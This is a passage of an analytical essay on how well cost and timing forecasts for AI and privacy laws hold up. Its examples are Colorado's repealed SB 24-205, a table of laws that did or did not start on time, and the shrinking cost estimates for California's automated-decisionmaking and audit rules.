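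The notes' conclusion rested on the assumption that companies would obey the law, so few cases would come to court. The attorney general's office would handle the remaining complaints within its existing budget. New York City's agency also received no new money for Local Law 144. The notes changed with the bill. In the first, the duties started in July 2025. The second moved the start to February 2026 and added that state agencies using AI would have their own compliance costs, to be worked out in later budgets.

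The final note also recorded a disagreement about what the law covered. The state's courts read it as covering any work that a computer completes without a human. They wanted $673,957 and 7.6 extra staff for the first year and almost as much for the second, mostly for probation services. The legislature's staff read the definition of an AI system more narrowly and put the extra cost at zero. Knowing about this disagreement before the vote would have been useful to a red-teamer, but the note came out three months afterwards.

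The most alarming forecast about companies came from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank that favours free enterprise. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) estimated that the law, if applied as written, would mean up to 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less economic output in 2030 through its effects on the technology sector. The whole state added 22,100 jobs in 2024.

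Young and colleagues' estimate of job losses grew in three steps. They started from research on the GDPR, which had found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by at least 17 percent compared with the United States. Applying 17 percent to the expected growth of venture capital in Colorado gave a loss of 328 jobs. Using the 39.6 percent fall in the amount raised per deal, from the same research, gave 764. They then assumed that the law would cut the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth by about 40 percent, which raised the loss to 30,359.

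The last step multiplies the result by 40, which the GDPR research does not support. That research measured investment in new ventures, and a fall in such investment does not mean that established companies grow 40 percent more slowly. The figure of 764 jobs is also a guess, because a state law on high-risk AI is much narrower than the GDPR, but it is at least based on measured data.

Young and colleagues separately estimated that companies using AI in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and law would lose about 40,000 jobs in 2030. They assumed that the law would raise production costs in those sectors by 1 percent, which they called highly conservative. Another estimate in the same report allows a rough check of that assumption. It put the law's human-resources cost for all employers at no more than $99.4 million a year, which in their model eliminated 1,290 jobs in 2026.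 At that ratio, losing 40,000 jobs corresponds to a cost of about $3.1 billion a year. The ratio will differ between sectors, but the comparison suggests that the 1 percent assumption adds a cost about 30 times larger than the human-resources cost, which they calculated from tasks and budgets.

They also mostly left out the law's effects on consumers, including any benefits. Their summary gives $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the body of the report gives that number as lost business sales and puts lost income at $4.1 billion. Neither problem affects the jobs figure.

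### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

The institute's forecast was conditional on the law applying as written. The law did not apply, so the forecast can't be scored, just as an exchange refunds the bets in a conditional market when the bill fails. Colorado's employment in 2030 won't show whether the forecast was right, because the law never took effect there. Opponents of SB 24-205 therefore can't use the forecast to show that the repeal saved 30,000 jobs, and supporters can't use the absence of those losses to show that the forecast was wrong.

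The fiscal notes' predictions are also untested. As staff predicted, the state did not need extra money to enforce SB 24-205, but that was because there was nothing to enforce. Nobody has tested the staff's assumptions that companies would comply and that the attorney general could manage on his existing budget.

Readers can still check a forecast's reasoning, such as whether a fall in venture capital deals supports a forecast about a whole sector. They can also check its condition, because the question "Will SB 24-205 apply as written on 1 February 2026?" had a definite answer. Debevoise reported doubts about this in July 2025, but the governor had given reason for doubt 14 months earlier by asking for amendments while signing the bill.

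The condition matters more to some users of the forecast than to others. Legislators deciding in August 2025 whether to change the law needed to know what would happen if they left it alone, so the institute answered the right question for them. A company deciding whether to hire compliance staff also needed to know how likely the law was to apply. If that chance were, hypothetically, 30 percent, a company that would spend $200,000 complying with the law would have an expected cost of $60,000 and good reason to wait.

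Opponents also argued that companies were leaving Colorado before the law applied, which would mean it did harm even though it never applied. This could happen. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements before FOSTA's new offence existed, and Young and colleagues warned that higher costs might make companies relocate. The best-known company to leave Colorado is Palantir, a data-analysis company, which announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The company gave no reason in its announcement, and Florida's lack of a personal income tax would appeal to executives regardless of Colorado's AI policy.

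Young and colleagues' own figures do not suggest that companies left Colorado in large numbers. Fifteen months after Polis signed the law, they still expected venture capital in the state to keep growing, and they ranked it fifth in the country for venture funding in 2024. A comparison of how many AI companies left or started in Colorado and in similar states before and after May 2024 would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have made one.

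### How often laws start on time

Two laws that failed to apply as written could be exceptions, so a forecaster can start with a base rate, the share of similar laws that applied as enacted. The table covers 12 well-known laws enacted since 2016 by the EU, an American state or New York City. Each put new duties on companies over data, online platforms or AI, left at least a month between enactment and application, and was originally due to apply on a date that has now passed. A law counts as on time and unamended only if its main duties started on that date with the text legislators first enacted.

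| Law | Enacted | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU | 2016 | May 2018 | On time, unamended |
| Consumer Privacy Act, California | 2018 | January 2020 | On time, after amendments |
| SB 7072 on platforms' moderation, Florida | 2021 | July 2021 | A court blocked it the day before |
| Local Law 144, New York City | 2021 | January 2023 | Enforcement began six months late |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code, California | 2022 | July 2024 | A court blocked it in 2023 |
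| Digital Markets Act, EU | 2022 | May 2023 | On time, unamended |
| Digital Services Act, EU | 2022 | February 2024 | On time, unamended |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, Utah | 2024 | May 2024 | On time, unamended |
| AI Act, EU | 2024 | August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months |
| SB 24-205, Colorado | 2024 | February 2026 | Postponed, then repealed |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, Texas | 2025 | January 2026 | On time, unamended |
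| SB 53, California | 2025 | January 2026 | On time, unamended |

Six of the 12 laws applied on time and unamended. Legislators amended one before it took effect, two started late, courts blocked two, and Colorado repealed its law. Three of the six AI laws applied as enacted. In the invented audit bill, the text had a 0.6 chance of surviving. Lowering that chance to 0.5 reduces the expected share of firms complying from 21 to 17.5 percent.

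Even if these 12 laws were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. They are not random, and "well-known" is the weak part of the selection rule, because people remember the laws that ended up in court. Including other laws could move the result up or down. A court blocked Montana's 2023 ban on TikTok, and Utah legislators replaced their 2023 law on children's social media accounts, so neither law took effect as enacted. Adding both makes six out of 14, or 43 percent. Adding only Illinois's 2024 law on AI in employment, which took effect on time in January 2026, makes seven out of 13, or 54 percent.

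A list of laws chosen by someone else gives a worse result. The website AI Law Tracker lists five landmark AI laws: the EU's, Colorado's, the Illinois employment law, California's SB 942 on labelling AI-generated media, and New York's RAISE Act on the most advanced models. New York's is not due to take effect until January 2027. Of the other four, only the Illinois law started on its original date. California moved SB 942 from January to August 2026. In July 2026, two months after Colorado's SB 24-205 was repealed, the site still listed it with the application date of the law that replaced it. A researcher who relied on that entry would count Colorado's law as delayed rather than repealed.

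Laws with a longer wait between enactment and their original effective date seem less likely to apply as planned. Seven of the 12 laws had a wait of more than a year, and only two of those, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, applied on time and unamended. Four of the five laws with a shorter wait did. Legislators give companies longer to prepare for demanding laws, which also attract more lawsuits and lobbying, so shortening the wait would probably not make a law more likely to apply as planned. A longer wait also gives opponents more time to act, and an election may fall within it.

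Another warning sign of delay is that a law depends on work others have not finished, though this sign is not reliable. The AI Act needed standards and Local Law 144 needed the agency's rules, and both started late. But the GDPR started on time even though many member states had not yet passed the national laws meant to accompany it, perhaps because companies could begin to comply with the GDPR from its text alone.

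Illinois's SB 315 has both features. Its audits are not due to start until January 2028, and auditors have no settled standard for what to examine. A forecaster could reasonably start from two laws out of seven, or 29 percent, when estimating the chance that the audits will begin on time under the present text. The estimate should rise if someone publishes an auditing standard by early 2027, and fall if Congress comes close to overriding state AI laws.

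## What happens when a forecast changes the rule it describes?

If a forecaster gives Illinois's AI audits a 29 percent chance of starting on time, a legislator who reads the forecast may find money for an auditing standard, and the audits may then start on time. The forecast would score badly even though it had helped. Similarly, officials who see a high cost estimate may narrow the rule, which makes the estimate wrong. Sceptics conclude that nobody can score forecasts about laws, because the people who decide the outcome read them first.

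California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), risk assessments and cybersecurity audits are a good test of that conclusion. The state's privacy agency estimated their cost in 2024, narrowed them in 2025 and estimated the cost again. It published enough of its calculations for outsiders to work out why the total fell.

### When no published figure can be right

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public prediction can be accurate even if people react to it, as long as they react gradually. Suppose a bill would cost $100 million as drafted, and legislators cut its cost by $1 for every $4 in the published forecast. A forecast of $100 million would lead them to cut the cost to $75 million, but a forecast of $80 million would be accurate, because they would cut $20 million.

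Lawmakers often respond to a forecast by either keeping a definition or replacing it, so their response isn't gradual. California's agency expected the broad version of its ADMT rules to cost $835 million in the first year and the narrow version $143 million. Suppose, for illustration, that it would choose the narrow version whenever the published estimate was above $500 million. Any estimate above that threshold would lead to rules that cost $143 million, and any other estimate would lead to rules that cost $835 million, so no single published figure would be correct.

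Economists can avoid this problem by publishing a separate estimate for each version of the rule, since both estimates can be right whichever version the agency picks. But only one version will apply, so the other estimate cannot be checked directly.

### How the consultants reached $3.5 billion

California voters created the privacy agency in 2020 and told it to write rules on all three subjects. The rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) let people find out when software makes important decisions about them and, in many cases, opt out. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the draft rules in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, dated August 2024. Several of them worked for the consultancy that estimated in 2019 that the state's privacy law would cost $55 billion.

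| Part of the rules | Firms covered | Cost per firm | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375 to $362,500 | $2,051 million |
| ADMT | 13,082 to 52,326 | $21,874 to $32,810 | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | Up to 52,326 | About $7,000 | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million |
| Total | | | $3,462 million |

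They estimated the cost of the audits by multiplying hours by hourly pay. A firm with revenue below $100 million would need 750 hours at $75, or $56,250, and one with revenue above $1 billion would need 1,250 hours at $290, or $362,500. They reduced the estimate by 30 percent for firms that already checked their security against a recognised framework.

The ADMT figure is much less solid. The consultants assumed a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the task for 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, which gives a midpoint of $27,342 per firm. They had no data on how many firms use such software for the purposes in the draft, so they averaged the results for 25, 50 and 100 percent of the 52,326 firms the privacy law covers. This is the same as assuming about 30,500 firms.

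Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that even the 52,326 is probably too high. They counted every smaller firm in certain industries as trading in the data of at least 100,000 people. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would have cut that group from 26,974 to 5,541.

The consultants then put the costs and benefits into a model of the state's economy. In the model, the $3.5 billion cost led to a $31 billion fall in investment and 98,000 fewer jobs in 2027. According to the California Department of Finance (2024), the assessment showed up to 126,000 fewer jobs in 2030 and 241,000 more by 2036. The later gains came from a predicted fall in cybercrime, the only benefit the consultants had put a dollar value on.

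### Two sets of objections

The Department of Finance generally agreed with the method but questioned the results for the wider economy. It asked the consultants to explain why they had called a 5.5 percent fall in the state's investment "small" and why they then projected that investment would rise by nearly 36 percent by 2036. It also pointed out that their percentages implied state revenue of about $2 trillion, whereas $6 billion is 2 to 3 percent of actual revenue.

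The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the rules, commissioned a rival analysis, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), which found a mistake in how the consultants had projected cybercrime. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown by about 529 percent between 2016 and 2023. The consultants divided that by eight to get 66 percent a year, which they then compounded. At that rate, losses would have risen 35-fold in seven years, but they rose only about sixfold, which fits a rate of 30 percent a year. By 2036, the projection at 66 percent is about 24 times the projection at 30 percent.

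With corrected rates, Genest and Williams put the savings in 2036 at $6.7 billion instead of $66.3 billion, though their own inputs seem to give $5.8 billion. Even $5.8 billion is more than ten times the $464 million that the consultants expected firms to spend that year. So the dispute over benefits depends less on the growth rate than on whether the rules would reduce cybercrime by 12.6 percent, as the consultants assumed. Genest and Williams traced that number to an IBM report on what makes data breaches more expensive, and saw no clear link between its categories and the rules.

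They also noticed that the consultants had used different baselines for costs and benefits. To estimate costs, the consultants assumed that firms already did most of the work a risk assessment requires. To estimate benefits, they credited the audits and assessments with a large fall in crime. If the rules would barely change what a firm does, they should not save it much.

Their objections to the cost figures were weaker. They were probably right that the hourly rates were too low, and adding health insurance and other benefits would raise the first-year cost by about $1 billion. They also wanted the figures to include firms outside California and the continuing work of handling people who opt out of ADMT. They claimed that job losses would be at least double the official figure but showed no calculation.

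### What the agency changed in May 2025

The agency's board voted unanimously on 1 May 2025 to put a narrower draft out for comment. The new text covers software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or jobs. The agency also removed targeted advertising from the rules and gave firms longer to begin the audits. The board adopted this version in July without further substantive changes.

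The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates the ten-year cost of the new version at $4.835 billion, down from $9.725 billion. The 2024 column in the table is a reconstruction that assumes each later year's cost is 22.5 percent of the first year's, the middle of the consultants' range. Its total is within 0.1 percent of the published one.

| Part of the rules | Ten-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, 2025 text |
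|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6,206 million | $3,438 million |
| ADMT | $2,525 million | $448 million |
| Risk assessments | $625 million | $621 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | $328 million |
| Total | $9,725 million | $4,835 million |

The agency used its own "knowledge and expertise" to estimate that the ADMT rules would now cover 10 percent of firms, or 5,233. Multiplying 5,233 by the old midpoint of $27,342 gives the new first-year estimate of $143 million, so the whole fall from $835 million comes from the smaller number of firms. The agency apparently did not lower the cost per firm, although it had also simplified the notices and deleted a duty to test some systems for discrimination.

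LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports the agency's prediction that 90 percent of the firms initially covered would no longer have to comply. That is true only if the first draft covered every firm. The drop is 83 percent if the first draft covered the 30,500 firms behind the $835 million figure, and 60 percent if it covered the number in the consultants' lowest case.

The audits account for more than half of the ten-year saving, and much of that does not come from the new text. The agency estimated that simpler requirements would cut the hours by a quarter. It also decided that every firm should already be using a security framework, because existing law requires reasonable security, so it applied the 30 percent discount to all of them. This new assumption accounts for $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, or a quarter to a third of the total saving, depending on which change is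 calculated first.

Some of the other results are odd. The predicted first-year cost fell by 64 percent, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), but predicted job losses for that year fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. Predicted ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the rules had become weaker. The agency attributed this to growing reductions in cybercrime once the audits were fully in place. A simpler explanation is that the ten-year period now ended in 2037 instead of 2036. Predicted benefits in the final year rose by 67 percent, which is about what one more year of growth would add at the rate Genest and Williams had said was wrong.

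The California Privacy Protection Agency also seems not to have updated its cost estimates for the alternatives. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, lists the rules at $4.8 billion and a "less stringent" alternative at $7.8 billion, which makes the weaker rules look more expensive.

### Did the forecast fail or succeed?

Nobody can say whether the $835 million forecast was accurate, because the broad rules, like Colorado's repealed AI Act, never applied. Judging the forecast's usefulness means asking whether it caused the rewrite and whether the rewrite improved the rules.

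It is unclear how much the estimate contributed to the rewrite. Business groups complained about the cost, but Governor Newsom argued in his April letter to the agency that the draft exceeded the agency's powers. The executive director and the board member who had led the drafting, both seen as favouring consumers, had also left in the preceding months. The agency might have narrowed the rules even if the estimate had been $200 million.

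Whether the narrower rules are better depends on benefits that nobody quantified. The consultants estimated the dollar value of the audits' effect on cybercrime but described the benefits of the rules on automated decision-making technology only in words. The agency had an estimate of what firms would save, $691 million in the first year, but none of what people would lose when far fewer firms had to tell them about the software or let them refuse it. Unions and privacy groups thought the loss was serious. Critics also warned that an employer could avoid the rules by describing its software as advisory, as many employers were able to do under New York City's hiring-audit law.

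A forecast that prompts a rewrite succeeds as a warning if the new version keeps most of the benefits at a lower cost. California's estimate cannot show whether this happened for ADMT, because it covered only one side of the comparison.

### Why exaggeration pays

Strategic forecasting means choosing a number for its effect on the decision. Opponents of a rule gain from a high cost estimate, which may persuade officials to narrow or drop the rule, while sponsors gain from a low one, which makes the rule easier to adopt.

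Suppose that a trade group's members would save $30 million if legislators narrowed the hypothetical hiring-audit bill. The group honestly estimates the bill's total cost at $48 million, but publishing an estimate of $120 million would raise the chance of narrowing from 20 to 50 percent. The exaggeration would increase its members' expected savings by 0.3 × $30 million, or $9 million. Damage to the group's reputation might outweigh that gain if someone later exposed the exaggeration. But if the exaggeration works, the original bill never takes effect, so nobody can check the estimate against its actual cost.

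Sponsors run more risk of being proved wrong, because if a low estimate helps to pass a bill, people can then measure what the law costs. An opponent's forecast that helps to defeat a bill usually can't be checked. Anyone who compares the two groups' records has to allow for this, because the opponents' most effective exaggerations will be missing.

Both sides of the California dispute used the same analysis selectively. In a statement on the final rules, CalChamber called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" but relied on its prediction of tens of thousands of lost jobs. According to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, the agency's director pointed out that the estimated cost had fallen from $10 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of that drop came from the new assumption about security frameworks.

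Selective quotation does not prove that anyone chose a number dishonestly. Several checks would give better evidence:

- **Corrections that hurt the analyst's own side.** Genest and Williams mostly found errors that favoured the agency, but they also corrected one that ran the other way. The consultants had counted eight years of growth where there were seven, which made cybercrime seem to grow more slowly. That is a small point in the memo's favour.
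- **New assumptions without new text.** An agency may have good reason to change its baseline, as California's did. It becomes suspicious when the same change would also reduce the benefits and the agency leaves those alone.
- **Estimates just below a threshold.** If California's agencies reported far more rules at $45 million to $50 million than at $50 million to $55 million, some of them would probably be shading their figures to avoid a full economic assessment.
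- **What companies tell investors.** A company that predicts ruin to a regulator but does not list the rule as a risk in its securities filings has told one audience something different. This works only for large claims, since a $362,500 audit is trivial to a company with $1 billion in revenue.

### What can be scored, and when

Most of the forecast cost cannot yet be compared with results, because firms do not yet have to meet the duties behind it. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025) explains, but firms do not have to obey the part on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) until 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) gives deadlines of the end of 2027 for risk assessments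 and April 2028 for the first cybersecurity audits, which cover firms with revenue above $100 million. Smaller firms' audits are due in 2029 and 2030.

The agency will still collect some of the answers, because firms have to report how many risk assessments they carried out for each kind of activity, including the use of ADMT for significant decisions. The outcomes, sources and dates would be easy to name now.

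| Forecast | Figure | Source of the answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using ADMT for significant decisions | 5,233 | Risk-assessment filings | April 2028 |
| Firms completing an audit | About 25,000 | Audit certifications | 2030 |
| First audit at a firm with revenue below $100 million | About $29,500 | A survey of firms and auditors | 2030 |
| Fall in cybercrime losses | 12.6 percent | A comparison of audited and unaudited firms | 2028 to 2030 |
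| Jobs lost in the first year | 92,000 | None | |

A simple score for the first three is the ratio of the forecast to the result. If 2,600 firms report using ADMT, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, and if 10,500 do, it was too low by the same factor. A low count will be ambiguous because some firms will wrongly decide that their software only advises a human and will file nothing.

Researchers could use the staggered audit dates to test the benefits of audits. A firm with revenue of $105 million must have an audit a year before one with $95 million, and the two are otherwise likely to be similar. If audits prevent breaches, firms just above the revenue threshold should suffer fewer of them in that year. Researchers would have to account for audits also uncovering breaches that firms would otherwise have missed.

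Nobody can measure the 92,000 jobs this way, because they amount to less than half of one percent of the state's employment, and many other events could change the total by as much in 2028.

Scoring the forecast for the abandoned 2024 draft is harder, but parts of it did not depend on the draft's text. The consultants assumed that California's losses from business email compromise, in which criminals trick staff into transferring money, would grow by 45 percent a year. Genest and Williams thought the rate should be 24 percent. The FBI's national figures show that these losses fell slightly, from about $2.9 billion in 2023 to $2.8 billion in 2024. One year of national data cannot settle a ten-year forecast for one state, but the decline is some evidence against both rates.

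Forecasters could also predict how a rule will be rewritten. In August 2024, for example, a forecaster could have estimated the probability that the final rules would cover targeted advertising, and people could have scored that forecast within a year. With a cost estimate for each version as well, companies would have known how much to set aside, and the agency would have known what each choice would cost. Each estimate also needs a date and a copy of the text it describes. Whenever an estimate changes, the agency should separate the effect of new wording from the effect of new assumptions.

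### Reviews that seldom happen

A post-implementation review is an official check, some years after a law takes effect, of whether it did what its makers predicted. Britain has one of the more demanding systems. Since 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a duty to review them within five years or explain why a review would be inappropriate. The independent Regulatory Policy Committee checks the larger reviews.

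Departments nevertheless miss many of the reviews the law requires. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, criticised departments in 2016 for doing too little to find out what their regulations had cost in practice. Nobody appears to publish a regular count of reviews due and completed, so it is hard to tell how many are missed. The legal duty also doesn't cover Acts of Parliament, though departments have promised since 2008 to send Parliament a memorandum on these three to five years after enactment.

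An early review may also reveal little. Britain's 2018 regulations on the cybersecurity of essential services, such as energy and transport, resemble California's audit rules more closely than most regulations do. The government reviewed them in 2020, concluded that it was too early to judge their long-term effects, and reviewed them again in 2022.

The obstacles are mostly practical. A minister who skips a review usually faces no penalty. By the time the review is due, the officials who made the forecast have often moved to other jobs. Companies rarely record compliance costs separately, so they have to guess years later. If nobody measured the problem before the regulation applied, reviewers have no baseline.

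California could remove several of these obstacles before the first audits in 2028 by asking a sample of firms to start recording their hours and breaches now. Setting aside 0.1% of the forecast compliance cost would provide $4.8 million. But the agency has budgeted only $129,035 a year to handle the new filings and complaints, or about $2.50 for each firm the privacy law covers.
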